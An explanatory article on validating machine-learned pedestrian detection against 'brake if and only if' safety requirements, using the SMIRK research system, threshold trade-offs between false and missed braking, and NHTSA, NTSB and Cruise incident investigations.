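# Validating learned components against deterministic safety requirements: false and missed activation

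## What does a deterministic safety requirement demand, and how does a learned component differ?

Many machines have a safety function, a part that should act when a particular danger arises. For example, a car brakes for someone in the road, a press stops when a hand enters it, and an aircraft system warns the crew that they are taxiing towards a closed area. Engineers usually write the requirement for such a function as a rule that it must act when the danger is present and otherwise do nothing. A rule like this, which includes no probabilities, is a deterministic safety requirement. Increasingly, the danger is recognised by a learned component, which consists of a model trained on data and the processing directly before and after it. Such a component gets most cases right and some wrong. Validating it means finding out whether its performance is good enough for a rule that allows no errors.

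SMIRK, an open-source research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, is a small and unusually well documented example. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its requirements, data, code and safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and warned against ever using it in a real vehicle. SMIRK's top requirement is that emergency braking shall start if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

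"If and only if" combines two rules. If D means "a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" and B means "the system brakes", the "if" half is D → B and the "only if" half is B → D. The system violates the first when D is true and it brakes too late or not at all, which is a missed activation. It violates the second when it brakes while D is false, which is a false activation. A system could trivially satisfy the first rule alone by always braking, or the second alone by never braking.

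For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but noted that the driver can still brake. They rated "ghost braking" as slightly less severe, but it can still kill, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it.

A false activation is one that occurs when the danger the function exists for is absent, even if something else is in the way. Braking for an animal or a traffic cone is a false activation for SMIRK, because its designers assume that other systems in the car deal with those. They define a collision as "imminent" when the time to collision is below four seconds, assuming that the car and pedestrian keep their present speed and direction. For a car travelling at 70 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian, four seconds corresponds to about 78 metres. A demand is any occasion that calls for the function to act.

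The rule also applies only under stated conditions, called the operational design domain. SMIRK's domain is limited to a single-lane rural asphalt road with clear markings, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian moving slower than 15 km/h, a car travelling at no more than 70 km/h, clear daytime weather and the sun overhead. Such a narrow domain makes the task much easier, but a person or a system has to detect when the car leaves it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a detector for fog or failing light may itself contain a learned component, in which case it will make errors of its own.

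### How engineers normally meet such a rule

According to the National Academies, engineers doing a functional safety assessment usually identify the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, choose safeguards, write safety requirements, build the system to meet them, and then verify and validate the result. They also monitor and maintain the system after release, and document the whole process for certifiers.

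SMIRK's four-second rule shows why this works well for ordinary software. The engineers refine the top requirement until it is simple enough to program: divide the distance to the object by the closing speed, and raise an alarm if the result is below four seconds. A reviewer can compare that statement with the few lines of code that implement it. A tester can try 3.9 seconds, 4.1 seconds and a closing speed of zero. These are sensible choices because software errors are more likely at limits and boundaries, as Daniels and Tudor note in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). If a test fails, a programmer finds the faulty line and repairs it. The finished code can be traced step by step back to the hazard.

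The amount of work required depends on the integrity level, a grade that engineers derive from the risk of the hazard. The grade can determine how rigorous the development must be. The main automotive standard, ISO 26262, uses grades A to D. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) count 83 software methods that the standard recommends more or less strongly depending on the grade. The grade can also determine how rarely a function may fail. In the general industrial scheme, a function at level 1 may fail on up to one demand in ten, and a function at level 4 on fewer than one in 10,000.

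*AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on large aircraft, sets an allowed probability per flight hour for each severity of failure condition: on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less for a major one, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. But in practice engineers have applied such numbers to hardware and have judged software by how rigorously it was developed.

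Hardware and software fail differently. Hardware parts corrode and fatigue at different rates, so equipment with many parts fails at unpredictable times but at a predictable rate. This is roughly how the general standard IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure, as quoted by a contributor to the safety mailing list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*. By the same definition, systematic failures are hard to predict accurately. Software doesn't wear out. Its mistakes are present from the start and appear whenever the right circumstances occur. Daniels and Tudor remark that an engineer who asks how reliable a piece of software is can expect the answer 1 or 0, which is usually unsatisfying. The FAA regards exhaustive testing of complex systems as impossible or impractical, so the applicant instead shows that the rigour of the development process matches the severity of a failure.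 Salay and Czarnecki describe the underlying assumption that enough rigour makes the remaining risk from software failure acceptable, without anyone having to measure an error rate.

Experts disagree about whether software should be given a failure rate. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor set out to refute, grant that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail in those circumstances. But because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, they conclude that failures in service form a random process which statistics can describe. Daniels and Tudor reply with counterexamples, such as a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. The dispute predates the current use of neural networks, but it matters a good deal for them.

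### From image to brake signal

The radar part of SMIRK only establishes that the car is about to hit something. The learned component has to determine whether it is a pedestrian. When the time to collision drops below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image (752 by 480 pixels) to YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf neural network for finding objects in pictures. The network has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, numbers that were adjusted during training until the outputs fitted the examples. It outputs boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score.

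The software treats a box as a pedestrian only when its confidence score is above 0.448. The developers chose this threshold using results on images held back from training, so that false detections stayed under a limit.

A second network then compresses the image and tries to rebuild it. If the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, the software rejects the image as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Hand-written rules then remove implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

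Any one of these stages can therefore cause a missed activation by rejecting a real pedestrian, whereas a false activation occurs only if a false detection passes all of them. The check for unfamiliar images is especially strict, because once it rejects an object, that object stays rejected whatever later images contain.

The hand-written rules and the four-second calculation are ordinary code that a reviewer can trace to a requirement. The detector's code, by contrast, is a general sequence of multiplications and additions that could detect bicycles if the parameters were different. The detector's 7.5 million parameters make it detect pedestrians, and no engineer derived any of them from the "brake if and only if" requirement.

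### Three meanings of "deterministic"

It is tempting to say that the requirement is deterministic and the network is not. This is wrong, or at least confused, because the word has three meanings here:

- Repeatability: the same input always gives the same output.
- Predictability: someone can work out from a specification what the system will do.
- Absence of probability: the requirement says "shall brake", with no percentage attached.

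The third is a property of the written requirement, while the other two are properties of the system. A neural network can have one of those two without the other.

Most networks in safety functions are frozen, meaning they stop learning before release. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calls such a model deterministic in the sense that it is repeatable and gives the same response whenever it receives an identical input.

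This holds except for an effect of computer arithmetic. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. A chip that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, ran one parallel sum ten times and got five different results, which differed at the sixteenth digit. When they fixed the order of addition, all ten runs agreed. For the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network, a single device typically produces exactly the same result each time, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two different chip designs need not use the same order.

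This usually matters very little for braking. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) gave 1,000 images to the same small network on the same processor and changed only the software routines that did the arithmetic. The output bits differed for every image, but the predicted label never changed. When they used 8-bit whole numbers instead of fractions, the output bits also matched across the ARM processors they tried. However, they warn that the differences affect anything that uses the raw scores, and they cite earlier experiments in which specially constructed images received different labels on different processors. A pedestrian whose score is just above 0.448 on the test bench could score just below it in the car. Engineers can remove this problem by fixing the order of addition or using whole numbers, which sacrifices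 some speed or precision, but the network will still make mistakes.

Those mistakes are systematic. If the network misses the pedestrian in a given image, it will miss the pedestrian in that image every time, and running a second copy of the same network on the same image gains nothing. The failures look random because the images arrive at random. Pai turns this into a definition:

P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) · P(x)

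Here the sum runs over all possible inputs x, wrong(x) is 1 if the model's response to x is incorrect and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. Only P(x) involves chance, because wrong(x) is fixed for a given model.

A learned component's failure rate therefore depends on its operating conditions as well as on the model. For example, a detector might miss everyone who carries a large umbrella and nobody else. If umbrellas appear in one demand out of 1,000 in a dry city and one out of 50 in a wet one, the rate of missed activations is twenty times higher in the wet city, even though the network is the same. This is why Pai treats a careful account of how inputs are distributed as part of defining the operational design domain.

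*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues instead that machine learning is stochastic by nature and so suffers from random as well as systematic errors, and that existing software standards do not fit it because they deal only with systematic ones. The two accounts mostly concern different stages. The randomness in the white paper comes largely from training, since another sample of data would have produced a model with different faults. Once the developers freeze a model, the remaining randomness comes from the world, including noise in the sensors.

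On this view, Ladkin and Littlewood are at least partly right in the old argument. Daniels and Tudor object that programs carry memory from one run to the next, so the chance of failure keeps changing. A detector that handles each image afresh has no such memory, though SMIRK's rule about rejected objects brings some back in. Their other objection, that the surroundings change in ways nobody listed, applies fully. A failure rate for a network is meaningful, but it can go out of date even if nobody changes the network. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both a level of development rigour and a numerical limit on failure for learned components in future.

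### Why nobody can write down "pedestrian"

A learned component differs mainly in being hard to predict. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this "apparent non-determinism" and attributes it to opaque inner workings and to the lack of functional requirements that an engineer could trace into the network. The automotive document ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted by Nolte, Salem and colleagues in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), defines an AI model as producing its output "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues add that a slight change in the input can change the output significantly. Repeatable output for identical inputs doesn't help here, because a camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice.

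An engineer who wanted to check the detector the way a colleague checks the four-second rule would need a specification that determines, for any image, whether it contains a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki ask what such a specification would look like and find no complete one. People seem to grasp categories like this partly through rules and partly through examples, and the rules alone never cover every case. This is also why engineers use machine learning for the task. If somebody could write the rules for recognising a pedestrian, a programmer could implement them.

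The National Academies say that the training data specify the correct functioning of the component, but that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. A written rule such as "below four seconds" covers infinitely many cases, while a training set covers only the cases in it. Between those cases, safety depends on the network responding smoothly, so that an image lying between two known examples gets a response between theirs. The sensitivity to small changes just mentioned is a reason to doubt that it always will. Salay and Czarnecki add that dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them.

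People also have to decide how to label the examples. Labelling rules must cover cases such as a pedestrian's reflection, which *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) uses to argue for written annotation requirements. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) reports uncertainty in driving projects about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, and describes teams that revise their instructions after annotators run into a gap. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) found that annotators read ambiguous instructions differently, and the carmaker's requirements may never reach the supplier directly. If the same labelling rules govern the training and test images, a test cannot expose a bad rule, because a network that ignores construction workers would lose no points for it against labels that leave them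 out.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 still work without a specification, counting the highly recommended ones double. By this count, about half do, for verification and testing alike. If there is a specification but people cannot interpret the model, 97 per cent of the testing methods still work, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. The exact values deserve little weight because they rest on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of each method, but they do suggest why safety assurance relies so heavily on testing once a neural network is involved.

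Developers can write partial specifications, such as "pedestrians do not fly." SMIRK's developers also required the detector to work for pedestrians of any size or appearance and in any upright pose, which excludes people sitting or lying on the road. Such statements can catch some errors, but they don't fully define a pedestrian.

Nolte and colleagues argue that many of these difficulties come from the open world rather than from learning, because developers cannot foresee every situation, and that a hand-written system would face them too. This seems right for the missing definition of a pedestrian. SMIRK gives some idea of which difficulties remain without an open world. In its simulator, a pedestrian is one of eight figures from a catalogue, including a construction worker, and the simulator labels every pixel that belongs to one. There is therefore no dispute about whether a reflection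 or a construction worker counts. Even so, the developers wrote a permitted rate of misses into the detector's requirements.

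## Why does reducing missed activations produce false ones, and what harm has each done?

If SMIRK's developers lowered its confidence threshold from 0.448 to 0.3, the system would brake for some pedestrians that it now misses. It would also brake for any shadow or signpost that scores between 0.3 and 0.448. Raising the threshold would have the opposite effect. Some real pedestrians score lower than some things that are not pedestrians, so no threshold eliminates both errors.

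Every decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System acts** | Correct activation | False activation |
| **System does not act** | Missed activation | Correct inaction |

Engineers summarise the two columns with two rates. The detection rate is the share of decisions with a danger present in which the system acts, so a system with a 95 per cent detection rate misses 5 per cent of dangers. The false alarm rate is the share of decisions with no danger present in which it acts.

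The figures in the next table are assumed. They describe a model whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no danger and on 3 when there is. For a better model, the scores when there is danger are centred on 4.

| Threshold | False alarm rate (both models) | Detection rate (first model) | Detection rate (better model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
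| 2 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 15.9% | 50.0% |

The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the system never acts, and ends at the top right, where it always acts. A detector that ignored the image and braked at random would give a straight diagonal between those corners. Better models have curves that bulge further towards the top left.

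Reducing missed activations produces false ones when only the threshold changes. At a threshold of 2, the first model detects 84 per cent of dangers. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises that to 98 per cent but increases the false alarm rate sevenfold. The better model detects 98 per cent while producing no more false alarms than the first model does at 2. Better sensors, data or training can reduce both errors, but developers still have to choose how to trade one against the other.

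### When braking is worth the risk

An "if and only if" requirement gives no help with that choice, because it forbids both errors and doesn't say how bad one is compared with the other. Suppose somebody does put a cost on each. Let C_M be the harm from a missed activation, C_F the harm from a false one, and p the probability that the danger is present, given everything the system has sensed. If the system acts, the expected harm is (1 − p) · C_F. If it doesn't, the expected harm is p · C_M. Acting is better when

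(1 − p) · C_F < p · C_M

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If false and missed activations are equally harmful, the system should brake when a collision is more likely than not. If a missed activation is 99 times as harmful as a false one, the system should brake as soon as the probability of a collision passes 1 per cent.

This rule assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that braking always prevents the harm a missed activation would cause. If braking prevents only half of that harm, because the danger appeared late, C_M in the formula halves and the 1 per cent threshold rises to about 2 per cent. The rule also needs p to be a real probability. A confidence score of 0.448 doesn't mean a 44.8 per cent chance of a pedestrian unless somebody has calibrated the scores.

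The harms also vary from moment to moment. Braking needlessly on an empty road does little harm, but braking needlessly in front of a lorry might kill someone, so one fixed threshold can't be right for both. Designers partly address this by responding in stages. *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to a truck maker from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists three: a warning, partial braking and full braking. A needless chime has a much smaller C_F than a needless emergency stop, so by the rule above the chime should come at a much lower probability.

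### Rare emergencies, frequent decisions

Real emergencies are so rare that even with a tiny false alarm rate, false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose a system makes 10 decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, and meets one real emergency in every 10,000 hours of driving. It would raise about 360 false alarms for each real emergency.

- Decisions per hour: 10 × 3,600 = 36,000
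- Decisions per emergency: 36,000 × 10,000 = 360 million
- False activations per emergency: 360 million ÷ 1 million = 360

Someone who drives for an hour a day would meet an emergency about once in 27 years and a false activation about once a month. Even if the system caught every emergency, only one activation in 361 would be genuine. By the cost rule, such a system does more good than harm only if a missed activation is more than 360 times as bad as a false one. To have only one false activation per emergency, the chance of a false activation would have to fall to about three in a billion per decision.

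The same reasoning shows where on the curve to stop. Let P be the share of all decisions in which a danger is present. Lowering the threshold a little raises the detection rate by some amount a and the false alarm rate by some amount b. This is worthwhile as long as

a / b > (C_F / C_M) · (1 − P) / P

With one dangerous decision in 360 million, and a miss 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, a must be at least 360,000 times b. Only the very steep start of the curve, close to the corner where the system never acts, meets this condition. A designer who cares far more about missing pedestrians than about braking needlessly may therefore still choose a threshold that misses some.

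The example overstates the number of false activations because errors come in runs. A network that misclassifies a shadow in one image will probably misclassify it in the next few too. If each run lasts ten decisions, the driver experiences 36 false activations per emergency instead of 360. Designers can also reduce the number of decisions, as SMIRK does with a radar check that excludes nearly all ordinary driving.

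Another remedy is to wait for confirmation. If errors in successive images were independent, requiring two detections in a row would cut a false-detection rate of one in a million to one in a trillion. They aren't independent, for the reason just given, so the real gain is much smaller. Waiting also leaves less distance for braking. At 70 km/h a car travels almost 2 metres in a tenth of a second and more than 19 metres in a full second.

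### Who can still prevent the crash?

The harm from either error depends on who can step in. A driver can make up for a missed activation only while watching the road. After a false activation, the driver can sometimes override the system with the accelerator, but the car has already slowed by then. The driver behind can't override the system and has to react to the slowing car.

If the following driver reacts after a delay and then brakes in the same way as the car in front, the gap between them shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. Assuming a delay of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 3 metres when the cars slow by 5 mph, 13 metres when they slow by 20 mph, and 47 metres when they stop from 70 mph. Someone driving one second behind at 70 mph has a gap of only 31 metres, and would avoid a collision in the first two cases but not the third. A heavy vehicle that brakes less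 sharply would need more room.

A false detection can be a nuisance or cause a fatal crash, depending on how long the brakes stay on and how close the vehicle behind is. Designers can make false activations milder by limiting how hard or how long the system brakes, but it will then also brake less when the danger is real.

### Unexpected braking in Teslas

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22002, into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed down sharply for no visible reason. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), counted 354 complaints over nine months and estimated that 416,000 cars were involved. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints, according to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Adding Tesla's records and removing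 duplicates brought the total to about 25,900 reports.

By its end, the investigation concerned cruise control and driver assistance (Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving), not emergency braking. NHTSA's earlier letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), had included emergency braking "as relevant". In the closing document, NHTSA describes the problem as separate from emergency braking because it never occurred with the assistance systems switched off. Emergency braking stays active even when they are off, and it gives audible and visible warnings when it intervenes.

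A car at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead that could explain the braking, and many described sunny weather with shadows on the road. They usually overrode it by pressing the accelerator. No car came to a complete stop or left its lane, and NHTSA identified no collisions. With the assumed delay of 1.5 seconds, a following driver would have lost roughly 7 to 13 metres of gap, which fits NHTSA's judgement that the loss was too small to lead to a collision.

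In mid-2021 Tesla had stopped combining radar with cameras and begun using cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" this change. The link is plausible, since a shadow can look like an object to a camera but reflects no radar. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the closing document gives no cause for the braking and does not mention a trained model.

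Tesla released software updates aimed at false braking in February and March 2022. Reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The system probably did improve, though it's hard to say by how much. NHTSA observed that complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so the counts partly measure publicity. They also leave out missed activations. A car that brakes less readily will produce fewer complaints about false braking even if it is no better at telling shadows from obstacles.

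NHTSA closed the investigation because the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" didn't justify going further. It added that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety defect.

### A false activation with a known cause

A recall in autumn 2021, one of the events that drew attention to Tesla's braking, has a much clearer connection with a learned component. On 23 October Tesla sent a new software version to cars in a test programme for Full Self-Driving, and by the next morning customers were reporting false collision warnings and false emergency braking.

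Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to two chips that could lose contact with each other when the car woke from a low-power state. The neural networks that process video on one of the chips then ran less consistently. Their output could include a negative velocity for a nearby vehicle, which made the car brake when no collision was imminent. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

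A learned component produced the wrong output because of a mistake in the ordinary software around it. Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault on demand, found the cause within a day and released a correction on 25 October without having to retrain a network. When Tesla filed its report four days later, all but 17 of the cars had installed that correction or a later version. If the network itself mistook certain shadows for lorries, engineers would have no faulty line to correct and no quick way of knowing which other shadows would have the same effect.

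### False emergency braking with injuries

NHTSA has also investigated false activations of emergency braking itself, and in these cases people have reported crashes and injuries. Such an investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation. If the concern remains, NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024). The largest of these cases, which covers Honda's CR-V and Accord, reached that stage in 2024.

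NHTSA describes the other three upgrades in *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), on the Volkswagen Atlas; *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), on the Honda Insight and Passport; and *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), on Daimler heavy trucks. The table gives the figures at the time of each upgrade.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | With a crash | With an injury |
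|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 156,376 | 264 | 2 | 8 |

One of the reports about Daimler trucks also involved a death. All of these reports "may relate" to false braking, so the figures aren't counts of proven false activations. Some drivers who reported seeing nothing ahead may have overlooked something, and many drivers who experience a false activation never report it.

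About one in 14 of the truck reports involved a crash, compared with one in 61 for the CR-V and Accord. A truck that brakes suddenly may be more dangerous to the vehicles behind it, or truck operators may report only serious events. The figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of its false activations were very short and reduced speed by 5 mph, which by the earlier calculation would leave a following driver with about 3 metres less room.

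Honda and Volkswagen both suggested that some customers did not adequately understand the system and its limits. Many customers complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal operation. Both sides could be right, because a system can brake when there is no hazard even though every part works as designed, leaving no broken part for a dealer to find. This happens when its sensors or software cannot tell a harmless scene from a dangerous one, a limit engineers call a functional insufficiency.

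Comparisons between similar vehicles are more informative than the totals, since their owners presumably complain about equally often. NHTSA found that the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 Atlas had an ordinary rate, and NHTSA continued investigating only the 2019 model. In the Daimler case, NHTSA compared three versions of Detroit Assurance with a different braking system, OnGuard. The three versions had similar rates of reports, but OnGuard had a significantly lower rate on the same models from the same years.

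This suggests that false activations depend a good deal on design. It doesn't show that OnGuard is better, because OnGuard might have either a better curve or just a higher threshold, which would make it miss more real dangers. In April 2026, with the case still open, NHTSA asked Daimler for information that would help settle this, including any required false positive rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve.

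None of the four investigations shows that a learned component was at fault. The questions to Daimler also cover misaligned sensors, false radar targets and interference from other vehicles' radars, any of which could make a truck brake unnecessarily without an error by a trained model.

Honda has since changed its software. American Honda's *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* (2026) concerns a condition that may affect the emergency braking system. In a related bulletin, the company describes updates that change when and how much driver assistance slows the car. Changes like these could reflect better recognition or just a higher threshold for braking.

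Drivers have also taken legal action over phantom braking. A jury found for Honda in a class action, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) describes a legal complaint by eleven drivers whose cars allegedly stopped without warning. The French transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults.

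### The death in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when designers try hard to avoid false activations. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had slowed from about 45 mph to about 39 mph before it hit her, because it was due to turn at the next junction. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

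| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
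| 0.2 | Suppression ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms might make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. It was also designed not to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe if the permitted braking could not prevent it.

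Both rules made false activations rarer or milder by accepting more missed ones, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene when the system did not. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Uber's design also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

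The suppressed second mattered less than the seconds before it. Based on the NTSB's speeds, the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. Instant braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, and within that limit the impact speed would still have been above 30 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres away. If it had predicted her path correctly, it could have stopped in less than half that distance at the same maximum braking.

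The NTSB criticised the system's inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path, along with the braking rules, the lack of safeguards and the company's safety culture, but it did not blame a trained model as such. Even if a network produced the changing classifications, hand-written rules discarded her tracking history and delayed the brakes. Uber later changed both rules, so that the system keeps an object's history after reclassifying it and brakes to lessen the impact of a crash it can't avoid.

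### When stopping and moving are both safety functions

The safe action in Tempe was to brake, but in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 the problem was what to do after braking. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 6 metres underneath it.

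An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Pulling over after a minor collision is a safety function because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Here the car pulled over when the conditions for doing so were absent, which was a false activation. It was also a missed activation of the rule that the car must stay still when someone may be underneath it. Making the car more cautious can't prevent both errors, because either staying or moving could be the cautious choice. The finding also doesn't establish whether a trained model or a hand-written rule made the mistake.

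### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

These incidents need to be weighed against the crashes that automatic emergency braking has prevented. The largest recent study comes from PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data on which cars have which equipment. *Partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) linked these data to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 US states and found that cars with automatic emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023.

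PARTS's later analysis, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, reports a reduction of up to 60 per cent in rear-end crashes that cause injuries, with the largest reduction among the newest cars.

The benefit is much smaller for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. PARTS found that cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 9 per cent fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with such people, the first statistically significant effect its studies had found for this group. SMIRK has this harder task of protecting people outside the vehicle.

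PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses a method called quasi-induced exposure, described in its appendix, because nobody knows exactly how far each car drove. The method compares crashes that the system could prevent with crashes that it should not affect, and uses the second group to measure how much the cars were on the road. If cars without the system have 100 crashes of the first kind for every 100 of the second, and cars with it have 51 for every 100, the estimated reduction is 49 per cent.

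This works only if the system has no effect on the second group. These studies often use crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind for that group. If false braking causes some of those crashes, it enlarges the comparison group and makes the system look slightly better than it is. Drivers who choose cars with emergency braking may also differ from those who don't.

A rough comparison with the Honda case suggests that these biases are unlikely to reverse the result. If one in 200 cars without emergency braking ran into a vehicle ahead each year, three million such cars would have 15,000 of these crashes a year. A 49 per cent reduction would prevent about 7,350 of them. NHTSA's file on the CR-V and Accord lists 47 crashes over several years. Even if the file included only one in fifty crashes from false braking, the total would be 2,350, well below the number prevented in one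 year.

The US considered the benefit large enough to make emergency braking compulsory on new cars, although NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* concerns a later deadline. But the people harmed are not always those who benefit, since someone who drives into a falsely braking car may gain nothing from its emergency braking. The PARTS figures also measure whole systems, including radar, brakes and ordinary software, so they don't show how many crashes a learned component prevented.

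## How is a yes-or-no requirement turned into targets for a model?

Since no network can satisfy "if and only if" perfectly, engineers replace each half of the rule with measurable limits, such as the largest share of pedestrians the model may miss. They can choose these limits by judgement, as SMIRK's developers mostly did, or calculate them from an accepted failure rate, as Pai does for an aircraft warning system.

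### SMIRK's two rules and their numbers

SMIRK's developers wrote one requirement for each of the system's two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking. For the "if" half, the pedestrian recognition component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision falls below four seconds. For the "only if" half, it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. A false positive, where the model detects a pedestrian who is not there, becomes a false activation only if the car then brakes.

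The "only if" requirement is narrower than the rule it came from. If the model mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian because the signpost resembles the pedestrians in the training data, the car brakes without cause, yet nothing has breached the requirement. Only a limit on the number of false positives covers that case, and Borg and colleagues set one among their performance targets:

| What the developers measure | Target |
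|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% |
| Error in the pedestrian's position within 80 m | At most 50 cm |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second |

The 93 per cent comes from a worked example in AMLAS, a published method for arguing that a learned component is safe. The position and sequence targets come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which sets requirements for a self-driving car approaching a crossing.

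Gauerhof and colleagues wanted reliable detection at 50 metres because they estimated that a car needs about that distance to stop comfortably from 60 km/h, losing 20 km/h each second. Braking at that steady rate takes only about 25 metres, so their figure leaves roughly 1.5 seconds before the car must start braking. They allowed one miss in five images because the software that receives the detections ignores a change lasting a single image.

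That last reason doesn't carry over to SMIRK so easily. Gauerhof and colleagues assumed a camera taking 30 images a second, so five images cover a sixth of a second. SMIRK's camera takes ten a second, so five images cover half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

Gauerhof and colleagues also mention a requirement that the car should not stop unnecessarily, but leave it out of their analysis. SMIRK's developers therefore took the idea of a limit on false positives from another study.

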